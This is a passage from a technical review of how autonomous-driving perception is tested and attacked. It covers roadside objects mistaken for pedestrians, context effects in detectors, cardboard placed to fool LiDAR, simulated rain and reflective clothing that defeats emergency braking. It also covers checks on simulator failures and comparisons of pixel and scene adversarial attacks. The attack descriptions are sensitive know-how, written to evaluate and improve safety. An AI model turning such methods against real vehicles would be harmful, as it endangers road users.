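Even the difference may overstate the effect of the objects. With objects present, the search could run up to 620 drives and count every goal met in any of them. Sun and colleagues don't give the number of drives for the empty roadside, where the search has nothing to change. If there were only a few, some of the extra goals may simply come from driving more often. The headline figure of 15 broken laws may also overstate the effect, since Apollo might break several of them without any objects, and the results for individual laws include no empty-roadside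 baseline.

The score also measures driving rather than detection, so some violations may come from a planner that is too cautious around objects Apollo has identified correctly. The examples show that perception errors caused some violations, but there is no count. I would therefore rely more on the bins mistaken for pedestrians than on the 15 laws.

### The same objects in other driving software

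Sun and colleagues also placed objects one type at a time to see how Apollo and a second open-source system, Autoware, would label them. Apollo ignored trees and hydrants but never bins, which it labelled as vehicles, bicycles or pedestrians. Autoware also labelled bins as pedestrians, and sometimes gave mailboxes, pine trees and hydrants the same label. It sometimes labelled benches, stalls and fences as vehicles.

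Sun and colleagues conclude that layouts made by TrashFuzz can also cause errors in Autoware, but their test doesn't show this. They placed objects at random along Autoware's path in a different simulator, CARLA, instead of using TrashFuzz to search for layouts. The result is arguably more worrying for a manufacturer, because it suggests that Autoware can mistake a hydrant for a pedestrian even when no adversary has chosen where to put it. The versions of Apollo and Autoware were both old (Apollo 7.0 was the latest that ran stably with LGSVL), so these particular confusions may not occur in current software.

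### When one object changes the detection of another

In most of these errors, Apollo got the added object itself wrong, but an added object can also make a detector miss something else in the picture. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one photograph at different places in a photograph of a living room. Faster R-CNN sometimes missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. As the elephant's position changed, the detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and at one position it relabelled a real chair as a couch.

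To measure this, they pasted objects into 29 photographs and moved each one across the picture in five-pixel steps. At every position they paired the new boxes with the original ones of the same class and averaged the overlap (IoU), counting a lost box as zero. A position counts as affected if the average falls below a threshold. The table gives the percentage of affected positions.

| Positions included | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
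|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers no original box | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

At the stricter thresholds, most of the counted failures are boxes that moved slightly, which would hardly matter to a car. At a threshold of 0.5, most of the effect disappears when the pasted object no longer covers anything, so ordinary occlusion explains much of it. The remaining 4.5% is the effect of context. This figure may understate the effect in busy scenes, because losing one box out of ten barely lowers the average.

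Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes, including a chain reaction in duplicate removal. If the pasted object hides part of a dog, the detector's confidence in the dog's box falls. The detector then keeps a neighbouring box that the dog's box had suppressed, and that box suppresses another. This chain reaction can't easily start when the pasted object doesn't cover another object.

A better explanation for those cases is that the network mixes features from a wide area around each box. In one picture, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box made no difference, but when Rosenfeld and colleagues also blanked everything inside the box except the cat, the label became "cat". Random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". In this picture, therefore, pixels that weren't part of the cat could change its label from inside or outside its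 box. Zhao and colleagues exploited the same dependence on background with their stop-sign stickers.

Wang (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, turned the effect into an automatic test called MetaOD. The test inserts an object that overlaps nothing already in the picture, runs the detector, and ignores any box on the new object. The other boxes should match those from the original picture. If they don't, the detector has made an error in one of the two pictures, and nobody has had to label anything. (Software engineers call this metamorphic testing: checking how two outputs should relate when the right answer is unknown.)

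MetaOD tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four public models. The edits changed the detection of other objects in 38,345 of 292,206 pictures (13.1%). In every error checked by hand, the detector had missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. In one street scene, inserting a vehicle made the detector stop detecting a cyclist and several cars.

The 13.1% rate overestimates how often this happens. After finding a failure, MetaOD moves the inserted object closer to the others and keeps the new picture if the failure persists. The per-detector counts show that the total includes 9,386 of these pictures, all failures. Without them, 28,959 of 282,820 pictures failed, or 10.2%, ranging from 8.4% to 12.3% across the eight detectors. Even this rate isn't comparable with the 4.5% above, because MetaOD inserts objects where errors are expected.

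Both experiments used flat cut-outs with sharp edges that real objects don't have, a problem Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Copying an object to another place in the same photograph still caused errors, so unlikely pairs such as elephants and sofas are a less probable cause, but the copy has cut edges too. Wang checked realism by comparing the mix of edge directions in each picture before and after the edit, and the two matched by 98% to 99%. This is a weak check because most of the picture stays the same, so even an unrealistic edit, such as a car floating in the sky, might pass.

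It is unclear how much of this applies to recent detectors. Transformer detectors could depend on context as much as the older ones did, or use it better.

### Ordinary objects and LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance by timing laser pulses, so any object that reflects a pulse adds points to the scan, whatever its colour. *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier attacks on LiDAR had drawbacks in practicality, flexibility and stealth. The alternative in its title is to use arbitrary objects. Sun and colleagues describe attacks of this kind, in which cardboard, signs or drones are placed where they add misleading points to the scan.

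At the NDSS security symposium, Zhu, Miao and colleagues presented an attack that uses cardboard and traffic signs on the road to fool LiDAR segmentation, which gives every point in the scan a class. The attack could hide a vehicle or make the system label road surface as roadside vegetation. These are ordinary objects in unusual places. TrashFuzz's placement rules would forbid a sheet of cardboard on the road, although the wind could easily blow one there.

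### Shadows and rain

Researchers have studied shadows more as a tool for attackers than as a natural cause of failure. Sun and colleagues cite an attack that uses a projector to cast shadow-like patterns and cause segmentation errors. They say it needs special equipment and white-box access, so it is more like a printed patch than the shadow of a tree.

Rain affects the whole image, and testers can't control how much of it falls on a real road. *GSRAIN* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) adds simulated rain of 0 to 13 mm per hour to driving scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting, the method that AdvScene uses. It models falling drops separately from the general look of a wet street.

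For the drops, they fitted the sizes and speeds to measured rainfall. While the camera's shutter is open, a drop of diameter D falling at speed V leaves a streak of length L, with opacity α:

L = V · T and α = D / L

where T is the exposure time. A drop 2 mm across falls at about 5.7 m/s. With an exposure of 5 milliseconds, it leaves a streak 29 mm long that hides only about 7% of the light behind it. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, the drop is one pixel wide at a distance of 2 m and narrower beyond that. Most of the rain between a camera and a pedestrian 30 m away therefore acts as a haze that lowers contrast, and only the nearest drops appear as streaks.

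To make the street look wet, an image generator trained on clear and rainy photographs darkens the scene and adds reflections. Wang and colleagues then rebuild the splat model from the edited pictures. When they tested object detection and complete driving systems, the change in performance varied from scene to scene. A manufacturer therefore can't measure the effect of 10 mm of rain per hour on one street and assume it will be the same on others.

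The causes of a failure are also hard to separate. If a detector misses a car in a GSRAIN scene, the cause could be the haze, the reflections or a fault introduced by the image generator. Rendering the drops and the wet street separately would at least show which of the two matters.

### Reflective clothing on a test track

The best physical evidence that ordinary scenes cause failures comes from tests of automatic emergency braking, which detects a pedestrian ahead and stops the car if the driver doesn't. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 cars at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips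 on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to 20 lux, the level the US government recommends.

The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the percentage by which the CR-V and CX-5 reduced their speed before reaching the dummy with low-beam headlights on.

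| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |

The strips had the clearest effect on the Mazda, which slowed for the dummy in black at every light level but never for the same dummy with strips. Without street lighting, the Honda didn't slow for the dummy in any clothing, so those results are not evidence against the strips or the jacket. Its response differed by clothing only under street lighting, and at 10 lux the difference was small.

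The jacket also helped the Mazda in the dark and at 10 lux, so different kinds of reflective clothing can have different effects. Kidd and Spivey ran no more than three trials per condition and crossing direction and did no statistical tests. Some odd results may be due to chance, such as the Honda slowing more for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (American Automobile Association, 2025) reports tests of newer cars with a more realistic outfit. The dummy wore a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road workers wear. In daylight, a 2024 Honda Accord stopped in all ten runs, five with the outfit and five with ordinary clothes. At night, with low beams and no street lighting, it responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothes and avoided the dummy in two. With the outfit, it didn't warn the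 driver or brake in any of the five runs. A 2025 Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run, day and night.

Five runs is a small sample. Even if the outfit made no difference, the Accord's three responses would all occur in the runs with ordinary clothes about one time in twelve. AAA also found that the outfit improved avoidance at night in some cases. But the Accord's result is consistent with the CR-V's, which never slowed for the reflective jacket, and the two results together make chance a less likely explanation.

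### What the track tests show about the detector

These tests measured warnings, braking and impact speed. Neither organisation recorded the bounding boxes or confidence scores inside the cars, so nobody knows whether the detectors missed the dummy. A detector could have found it in too few frames for the tracking software to confirm a pedestrian. The car could also have tracked the dummy correctly but decided too late that it was in the way.

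The Accord gave no warning in these runs, although it warned the driver first in every run where it braked. This is some evidence that it did not recognise a pedestrian in its path, since a warning would have been likely if it had recognised one and only held back the brakes. AAA calls the worst results a "complete loss of detection", which is plausible but goes beyond what the instruments recorded.

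IIHS says the cause isn't clear. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the system may treat strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of a whole person. Another possibility is that the reflected headlights overexpose part of the camera image, which would fit the Accord's good results in daylight. Two of the three cars IIHS tested had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that failed with the strips had radar. The radar didn't prevent that failure, though it may have been unable to trigger the brakes unless the camera also detected the person.

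The standard IIHS test at that time used dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night version. Kidd and Spivey warn that always testing with the same dummy may encourage manufacturers to design for that dummy, and they recommend varying its clothes.

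## Is a failure found in simulation a real one?

Some cars in the braking tests hit the dummy, so those failures were real even though nobody knows exactly why they happened. A failure in a simulator needs more checking, because the scene or the image may be at fault instead of the detector. A reported failure can be false in four ways, each with its own check.

| What may be wrong | How to check |
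|---|---|
| Nobody could recognise the object, so the label is wrong | Measure how much of it is visible, and ask people to find it |
| The scene could not occur | Compare it with the operational design domain and with rules for that kind of place |
| The detector would have missed the object anyway | Run the same view without the suspected cause |
| The detector is reacting to a fault in the rendering | Photograph a real version of the scene, or at least render it with a different 3D model |

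### Wrong labels

A simulator records where it puts each object, and testers use this record as the label. The label stays the same when a lorry hides a pedestrian completely or the street is too dark to see one. If the detector then reports no pedestrian, the test counts this as a failure, although no detector could have done better.

The renderer can catch the simplest cases by counting pixels:

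visibility = pixels of the object in the image ÷ pixels it would cover with nothing in front of it

A tester might set aside any object with a visibility below 0.2. That threshold doesn't catch darkness, glare or fog, so people should also look at the images. They shouldn't see the labels first, and some images should contain no object, since otherwise they could guess that there is one.

The pole that Hamdi and colleagues put in front of their objects may have made some labels wrong, because it could hide much of a narrow object, such as a motorbike seen from the front. They found difficult views of a simple motorbike model and tried them on two detailed ones. Without the pole, these views made YOLOv3 fail in 0.8% and 3.2% of renders. In the experiment with the pole, it failed in 90.8% and 94.0%. This is probably because the pole hid most of the motorbike, whichever model was used, in which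 case a person might not have recognised it either.

### Impossible scenes

Software can reject many impossible scenes before rendering them. Sun and colleagues did this with placement rules for bins and trees. Attaoui and colleagues mapped the lanes in their simulated town by hand and rejected any scene in which the test car was outside them.

Such rules can also exclude scenes that do occur. Attaoui and colleagues justify their ban on close-ups of other cars partly by saying that LiDAR usually keeps a self-driving car from getting that close. But in a traffic jam, a van may well fill much of the car's view. A tester could look for similar scenes in recorded drives before discarding a whole category.

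### Failures that would happen anyway

If the suspected cause is something added to the scene, such as a bin, rain or a printed patch, the tester can remove it, render the same view again and compare the detector's results. Attack gain is based on this comparison. A camera angle can't be removed, so the tester has to replace it with an ordinary one and see whether the detector finds the object.

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), whose *3DB* toolkit searches rendered scenes for failures of vision models, compared an image classifier's accuracy on renders and real photographs. They rendered 16 objects in easy poses on a plain white background. The classifier recognised the bowl in only 17.5% of its renders but in 84.0% of real photographs of bowls. If it also fails on a bowl rendered from an odd angle, the angle may not be the cause. The classifier recognised the lemon in every render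 but in only 76.0% of real photographs of lemons, so testing in simulation can also miss failures.

If a detector misses a car both with and without rain, the tester should still count the miss as a failure but not attribute it to the rain.

### Faults in the rendering

A rendered car may have paint that looks like plastic, or edges sharper than any camera would record. Leclerc and colleagues measured the effect of surfaces by covering ordinary objects with animal skins such as zebra or snake. This lowered a classifier's accuracy by 90% to 95% on images it had previously classified correctly. An inaccurate surface could therefore cause a failure even if the shape, viewpoint and light are correct.

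Rendering the scene again with a better 3D model is an easy first check, and the failures on Hamdi and colleagues' simple car disappeared under it. A failure that persists could still come from a fault in the renderer, which both models share, so reproducing it in a photograph of a real object is more convincing.

### Photographs of rendered scenes

Hamdi and colleagues photographed a toy car from an angle that their generator had predicted would be difficult, and YOLOv3 gave the photograph the same wrong label as the render. This is only a demonstration, but they also give failure rates for a toy motorbike, which they photographed using a phone and an office spotlight. The detector failed on 21% of the photographs taken from the generator's views and 4.3% of those taken from random views.

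The generator's views were therefore harder in real photographs too, with a failure rate about 17 percentage points higher, but the detector still found the motorbike in nearly four out of five of them. Hamdi and colleagues don't say how many photographs they took, and the 4.3% failure rate could be a single failure in 23. It is also unclear how much of the effect disappeared outside the simulator, because YOLOv3 had missed between 16.8% and 92.0% of rendered motorbikes in the generator's views, depending on the 3D model.

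Leclerc and colleagues compared renders with photographs more carefully. They built a 3D model of a real studio room, scanned or downloaded models of real objects, and searched for poses and positions that made the classifier fail. For each object, they chose five renders that the classifier got wrong and five that it got right. They then recreated each scene in the real room, used a phone app to line up the camera with the render, and took a photograph. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both.

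This figure is more informative because the sample had equal numbers of failures and successes. A classifier that failed on every photograph would have reached only 50%. The equal split also means that at least 70% of the rendered failures carried over. With fewer, the overall figure would be below 85% even if every success had carried over.

Agreement was lower for metal objects, such as a hammer and a drill, than for a bowl or a sandal. Leclerc and colleagues explain that ordinary 3D scanning can't capture how reflective a surface is and tends to record reflections as part of the object's colour. They adjusted the surfaces by hand to compensate. This is a problem for driving because cars are shiny. Hamdi and colleagues gave every object a semi-metallic surface, so the effect they found of reflections on YOLOv3 is among the results that most need checking with photographs.

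Overall agreement can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. When Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt their cabin scenes in a real car, the answers about the driver's expression and gender and the presence of a phone differed in only 2% of cases. The answers differed more often for luggage in the back and for a seat belt worn over a black shirt. A carmaker that wants to detect unfastened seat belts should therefore check the agreement for seat belts rather than the overall figure of 89%.

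For cars, the evidence is less direct. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) reports that no dataset existed with real scenes that exactly matched generated ones. It instead cut two cars out of real photographs, covered one with the other by varying amounts, and did the same with generated images. The effects of covering the car ranked in nearly the same order in both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but this doesn't show whether the model fails equally often on both. The real images were also collages, so their edges may have looked artificial.

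### Real footage and its reconstruction

Testers who start from recorded drives don't have to rebuild scenes by hand. Software reconstructs the street from the recording and renders it from the original camera positions, so each render has a matching photograph. Testers then run the detector on both images.

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) made this comparison with three camera-only 3D detectors on nuScenes. A NeRF, or neural radiance field, is a network that learns the colour and density of a scene and can render it from new positions. The reconstruction software did not train on the test frames. All the scenes were in daylight without heavy rain, so the comparison doesn't cover the conditions that are hardest for cameras.

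A detector can have the same mAP on the photographs and the renders while missing different cars. For example, it might find 80 of 100 cars in each set but miss a different 20 each time, so that no failure in the renders occurs in the photographs. The 2024 study therefore also measured detection agreement, which scores the two sets of boxes against each other and averages the results. This measure is more useful than mAP for checking whether particular failures are real.

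*NeuroNCAP* (2024) compared how UniAD and VAD, two systems that plan a car's path from camera images, performed on photographs and on renders. On 14 nuScenes sequences, the planned paths were very similar, and the collision rates on renders were similar or lower. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about individual detections, because a planned path can stay the same when the system misses a parked car at the side of the road.

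These comparisons work best along the recording car's original route, but a scene search needs to move the camera and the other vehicles. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to Gaussian splats when the camera moves a few metres away, as in a lane change. Holes appear where the recording car never had a view, and stray blobs float in front of surfaces. The recording usually contains only one pass along the street, so many wrong arrangements of blobs fit it equally well. There is usually no photograph from the new position, so nobody can measure the error directly. A small gap between simulated and real results on the original route is therefore weak evidence that a failure found one lane over is real.

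### Turning simulator output into realistic images

Attaoui and colleagues tried to remove the simulator's artefacts with a generative network. Their method, DESIGNATE, produces each test image in three steps:

1. The AirSim simulator places the car and outputs a map that gives the class of every pixel, such as road, building or car.
2. Pix2PixHD, a GAN trained on street photographs paired with such maps, turns the map into an image that looks like a photograph.
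3. The segmentation network under test labels the image, and the software compares its answer with the map from step 1.

The map contains no textures, so AirSim's artificial surfaces never reach the network under test. It also provides the label without extra work. But it contains no information about light, so the shadows and colours come from the GAN, and a tester can't use this method to find out whether a low sun causes a failure.

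The label is correct only if the GAN draws everything on the map, and sometimes it doesn't. When Attaoui and colleagues added the GAN to DeepJanus, distant cars disappeared from the images. They think this was because the training photographs contained no cars that small. They consider such cars irrelevant to driving, but a pedestrian at the same distance would matter to a fast car.

TACTIC, which uses a GAN to change the weather in real photographs, had a worse version of this problem. In its images of rain and daytime snow, the median overlap between the labeled cars and the network's output was 10%, compared with at least 80% for sun, night and snow at night. Attaoui and colleagues found no visible cars in the rain and daytime snow images, which anyone who trusted the labels would have reported as the network's worst failures.

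DESIGNATE has a filter for missing objects. It also runs the segmentation network on AirSim's own picture and rejects the realistic image if the network does much worse on it than on AirSim's. A network trained on photographs should do better on the realistic image, so a large drop suggests that the GAN left out a car. However, the filter also rejects real failures that appear only with realistic textures, and it lets through an image with a missing car if the network did badly on AirSim's picture too. Attaoui and colleagues accept that the filter may not be fully effective.

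The GAN had opposite effects in two experiments. In the city, the search found worse failures with the GAN (a median overlap of 0.77 for cars) than without it (0.84). On simulated images of Mars, the search found milder failures with the GAN (an overlap of 0.49, averaged over all classes) than without it (0.32). Attaoui and colleagues conclude that plain simulator images hid real failures in the city and created false ones on Mars, where the simulator was cruder. Both conclusions may be right, but the scores alone can't prove them, because a GAN that leaves out cars would also produce worse results in the city. Retraining provides better evidence, because training the network on the generated images improved its results on real photographs.

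### Testing without labels

Many simulators can't output the labels that a test needs. PANGU, a simulator that space companies use for planetary surfaces, doesn't say which pixels are rock and which are sand. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, therefore replaced the comparison with a label by signs that the network is probably wrong. Their method, ORBIT, can use any of four scores:

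- Mirror consistency: run the network on the image and on its mirror image, flip one of the answers back, and measure how well they match.
- Noise consistency: add random noise to the image and measure how much the answer changes.
- Surprise: measure how far the activity inside the network is from its activity on the training images.
- Dropout: switch off random parts of the network several times and measure how much the answers vary.

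They tested the scores on labeled Mars images so they could grade the results afterwards. Lower overlap means the search found worse failures.

| What guided the search | Median overlap with the true classes |
|---|---|
| Mirror consistency | 0.44 |
| Noise consistency | 0.48 |
| Surprise | 0.50 |
| Labels (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 0.63 |
| Nothing (random scenes) | 0.64 |

Three of the four scores worked about as well as labels, while dropout did barely better than random scenes. Mirror consistency probably did best because a mismatch proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, whereas a network can be unsure and still be right. The mirror test needs a network that handles flipped images well, so Attaoui and Pastore first retrained theirs on a set in which half the images were flipped.

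Mirror consistency can't find errors that the network makes on both the original image and its mirror image. If it labels a rock as sand in both, the answers match. On roads, mirroring also reverses the lettering on signs and turns a left arrow into a right one, so a tester would have to leave out some classes or adjust their labels.

These scores are only a guide to where to look. Attaoui and Pastore recommend grouping similar images and having engineers inspect about five from each group to work out the right answer. They also expect people to label the images before retraining on them. When no labels are available, ORBIT needs a different GAN, CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired simulator images and photographs. With CycleGAN, a small rock in the simulator is more likely to be missing from the final image.

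### Images from diffusion and world models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in one or more steps, often guided by a text prompt or another image. A driving world model generates video of the road ahead, and can show how the view would change if the car braked or turned. Both learn from real images, so they can produce cluttered pavements, worn paint and wet asphalt that would take a 3D artist days to build, and can fill in parts of a street that no camera recorded.

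A conventional renderer starts from a list of objects with exact positions, and the labels can be computed from that list. A diffusion model has no such list, and Attaoui and Pastore say it is infeasible for one to generate both a landscape and a matching map of its classes. That may be too pessimistic, since a tester can draw the map first and have the model generate an image to match it. Someone still has to check the image against the map, because the labels describe what the tester requested and the model may not have produced it.

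Editing part of a real photograph is safer, because labels outside the edited area stay valid if the pixels there don't change. The painted objects of Mütze and colleagues were edits of this kind. Changing the weather alters every pixel, so any label could become wrong, as TACTIC's missing cars show. In generated video, labels can also become uncertain over time. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and doesn't come out, the model may have dropped them from the scene, and there is no record of where they should be.

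Using a stronger detector to label the images is risky because the two detectors may make the same mistakes, which the test would then miss.

Che and colleagues use diffusion in a more limited way, to repair splat renders. They found that a repair network given only the damaged render still produced blurry or invented content, so they also give it the nearest real photograph and a rendering of the LiDAR points, which show where the surfaces were. Another network then transfers the corrections to the splat model so that an object looks the same from different positions. They report that this narrows the gap between renders and real images for perception. Whatever appears in areas that neither the camera nor the LiDAR reached is still a guess, so a tester shouldn't count missed objects there as failures.

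### How many of 100 failures survive?

Suppose a search returns 100 scenes in which a detector missed a car, and the tester blames a low sun. The pass rates in this table are invented, except the last, which is within the range consistent with 3DB's results.

| Check | Share that passes | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| People can find the car in the image | 90% | 90 |
| The scene could occur | 80% | 72 |
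| The detector finds the car when the sun is high | two thirds | 48 |
| The detector also misses the car in a real version of the scene | 75% | 36 |

Doing the quickest checks first saves work, because only 48 scenes reach the slowest one. Looking at an image takes seconds and moving the sun takes one more render, while rebuilding a scene with a real car could take a day.

The number of failures that remain depends heavily on the last pass rate. It would be 10 instead of 36 if only 21% of the failures carried over, as with the toy motorbike, and 48 if all of them did.

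The calculation also assumes that each check rejects the same share of scenes whatever the other checks find, but a strange scene is probably more likely to have a wrong label or a rendering fault as well. About 67 of the 100 failures would remain if the problems overlapped as much as possible, and only about 12 if no scene had more than one problem. A tester should therefore run every check on the same scenes and record each result, instead of multiplying averages from different studies.

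Few testers could rebuild all 48 scenes. If they rebuilt 12 chosen at random and the detector missed the car in nine, the best estimate would again be 36 real failures, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21 to 45.

In the 24 scenes that failed the sun check, the detector missed the car under a high sun too, so the low sun doesn't explain the misses. They may still be real failures with another cause, such as the car's colour or the camera angle, and the tester should look for that cause before discarding the scenes.

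## What does each kind of attack teach, and does one repair cover both?

DAG, the pixel attack by Xie and colleagues, cut one detector's mAP from 58.70% to 3.61%, and YOLOv3 failed on 80.5% of the scenes chosen by SADA's best generator. We can't tell from these figures which kind of attack is stronger. DAG could change every pixel slightly, while SADA could turn the camera to almost any angle but had only eight numbers to adjust, and there is no common scale for comparing pixel noise with degrees of rotation. The baselines also differ, because many pixel-attack evaluations count only objects that the detector found before the attack, whereas YOLOv3 already failed on 46.2% of random SADA scenes. Finally, a fall in mAP over a whole dataset measures something different from the share of scenes in which one confidence score drops to 0.3.

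A fair comparison needs the same model, the same starting images and a single definition of failure.

### Both attacks on the same rendered objects

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, came close to this. They attacked image classifiers and a system that answers questions about pictures, but no detectors. They rendered 3D models from 55 categories, kept images that the classifier labelled correctly, and then changed either the pixels or the physical parameters behind the picture. For both attacks they measured how much the picture changed:

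p = √( (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Δyᵢ‖² )

N is the number of pixels, and Δyᵢ is the change in the three colour values of pixel i, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If every colour value changed by 1/255, which is one step in an image file, p would be about 0.0068.

The first experiment used a differentiable renderer, 233 images and two classifiers (AlexNet and ResNet-34). The table gives the success rate as a percentage and the average p in thousandths.

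| What the attack changed | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: p | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00 | 5.7 | 99.57 | 5.1 |
| Surface directions | 89.27 | 10.8 | 88.41 | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.61 | 25.8 | 14.16 | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.88 | 25.8 | 3.43 | 55.2 |
| All three physical properties | 94.42 | 18.1 | 94.85 | 16.4 |

The combined physical attack succeeded almost as often as the pixel attack, but it changed the image about three times as much. Most of its success probably came from changing the direction the surface faces at each point. The renderer stores this direction as two angles per pixel, or 401,408 numbers for a 448 by 448 image, so the attacker can adjust two-thirds as many numbers as in the pixel attack, which sets 602,112. Nobody could reshape a real car in that much detail. Attacks on lighting and material, which affect many pixels at once,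 did far worse.

The second experiment is more like a scene search. It used Blender with 14 parameters: five for the light and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. Out of 102 images, the pixel attack succeeded on 99 against AlexNet and all 102 against ResNet-34. The physical attack succeeded on 14 against AlexNet and 6 against ResNet-34.

These low counts don't show that classifiers cope well with new scenes. The search penalised any change to the picture, to keep both attacks hard to see, and turning an object changes nearly every pixel on it. Zeng and colleagues also started from the two images in each category that the classifier labelled with the most confidence. Without any attack, ResNet-34 mislabelled 31% of the ordinary test renders. Some of those errors must be due to odd 3D models, but failures were clearly common. Few of them could be reached by a barely visible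 change to a view that the classifier labelled confidently.

The two attacks also found different failures. Zeng and colleagues took the images that the pixel attack had produced and searched for surface directions, lighting and materials that would render to the same picture. AlexNet still gave the same wrong label in only 8 cases, and it gave the correct label in the great majority of the others. A tester who searches only through scene parameters will rarely find the failures that pixel noise causes. Zeng and colleagues suggest a defence that fits a 3D scene to each incoming image and renders it again. On a street, this would require reconstructing everything in view for every frame.

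### A comparison on a detector

Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2020), in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, compared the two kinds of change on YOLOv3. Their attack gives an object in a photograph a new appearance:

1. Remove the object and fill the gap with plausible background.
2. Use a network to separate the object's shape from the appearance of its parts.
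3. Collect the appearances of several real objects of the same class and mix them, with separate proportions for each part.
4. Paint the new version into the photograph in the old pose and run the detector.
5. Adjust the proportions by gradient to raise the detector's loss, and repeat for ten steps.

This attack edits an image file, but it can't set pixels freely. For example, it can only give a cow a blend of other cows' coats, so the result is closer to a change of scene than to noise. It can also move or resize the object.

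| Change to the photograph | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2 |
| Appearance of one object | 62.4 |
| Appearance and position of one object | 59.5 |
| Appearance and position of two objects | 46.5 |
| Pixel noise of up to 8/255 inside one object's box | 58.7 |

In Shetty and colleagues' experiments, changing one object's appearance lowered the detector's score by 18.8 points. They report a drop of more than 20 points for this change, but the drop was that large only when the adversary also chose the object's position. Changing both did about as much harm as ordinary pixel noise confined to one box. Zeng and colleagues found a wide gap between the two kinds of attack, but it disappears here, probably because these edits are allowed to be visible.

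Part of the drop may not come from the adversary. The photographs came from COCO's training set, which the detector had learned from, and it scored only 46.1 on unseen COCO images. The table also has no row for an object repainted with its own appearance, which would show how much repainting alone lowers the score.

People still recognised most of the edited objects. By majority vote among three observers, 93% of edited objects matched their label, compared with 99% of real ones. The observers rated most edited objects 2 or 3 out of 5 for typicality, and most real ones 4 or 5. Atypical objects are useful to a tester looking for rare cases, but the ratings don't measure how often such objects appear on a road.

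Shetty and colleagues also report a success rate of 75% for edited objects and 59% for untouched objects in the same picture. They count any fall in confidence as a success, so random changes in confidence would succeed about 50% of the time, only slightly less than the rate for untouched objects.

### What a tester can learn from a failure

A pixel attack measures local sensitivity, which is how little an image has to change before the detector's output changes. A tester can gradually raise the perturbation budget and record when the detector misses each object. If it misses one car at 1/255 and another only at 6/255, its detection of the first is less stable. Testers can use these thresholds to rank objects or detectors, but an engineer can't learn from them what about the first car caused the problem.

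A failure found by a scene search comes with the settings that produced it, so the tester can change them back one group at a time. Zeng and colleagues did this with light, rotation, position and colour, which gives 16 combinations per image. In one image, the effects of colour and rotation roughly added up. In another, rotation did little by itself but made the classifier much worse when combined with the colour change, which testing one parameter at a time would have missed.

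With hundreds of failures, software can look for a rule that many of them share. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, did this for SqueezeDet, the driving detector that Dreossi and colleagues had tested. They described traffic situations in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, and rendered them in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The procedure runs as follows:

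1. Write a program for one situation, such as a car pushing in across a striped traffic island 5 to 20 m ahead.
2. Draw 950 scenes from it, render them and run the detector.
3. Mark each image as correct or incorrect.
4. Give the scene parameters and the marks to a rule learner. A decision tree repeatedly splits the scenes by one parameter. The other method, anchors, looks for a short list of conditions under which nearly all scenes get the same mark.
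5. Add the rule to the program, draw 500 new scenes and count the incorrect images again.

| Situation | Incorrect before (%) | Incorrect with the rule (%) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | 34.7 | 87.2 | A "Pranger" model, within 8.84 m, on one part of the road |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7 | 44.9 | From 7:30, any weather except "neutral", first car nearer than 11.3 m |
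| Three cars merging, sun ahead | 38.3 | 83.4 | Up to 8:00, "neutral" weather, one car heading at most 218°, another with little red in its paint |
| One car cutting in, one over the centre line | 10.4 | 57.3 | Three particular models in particular colours |

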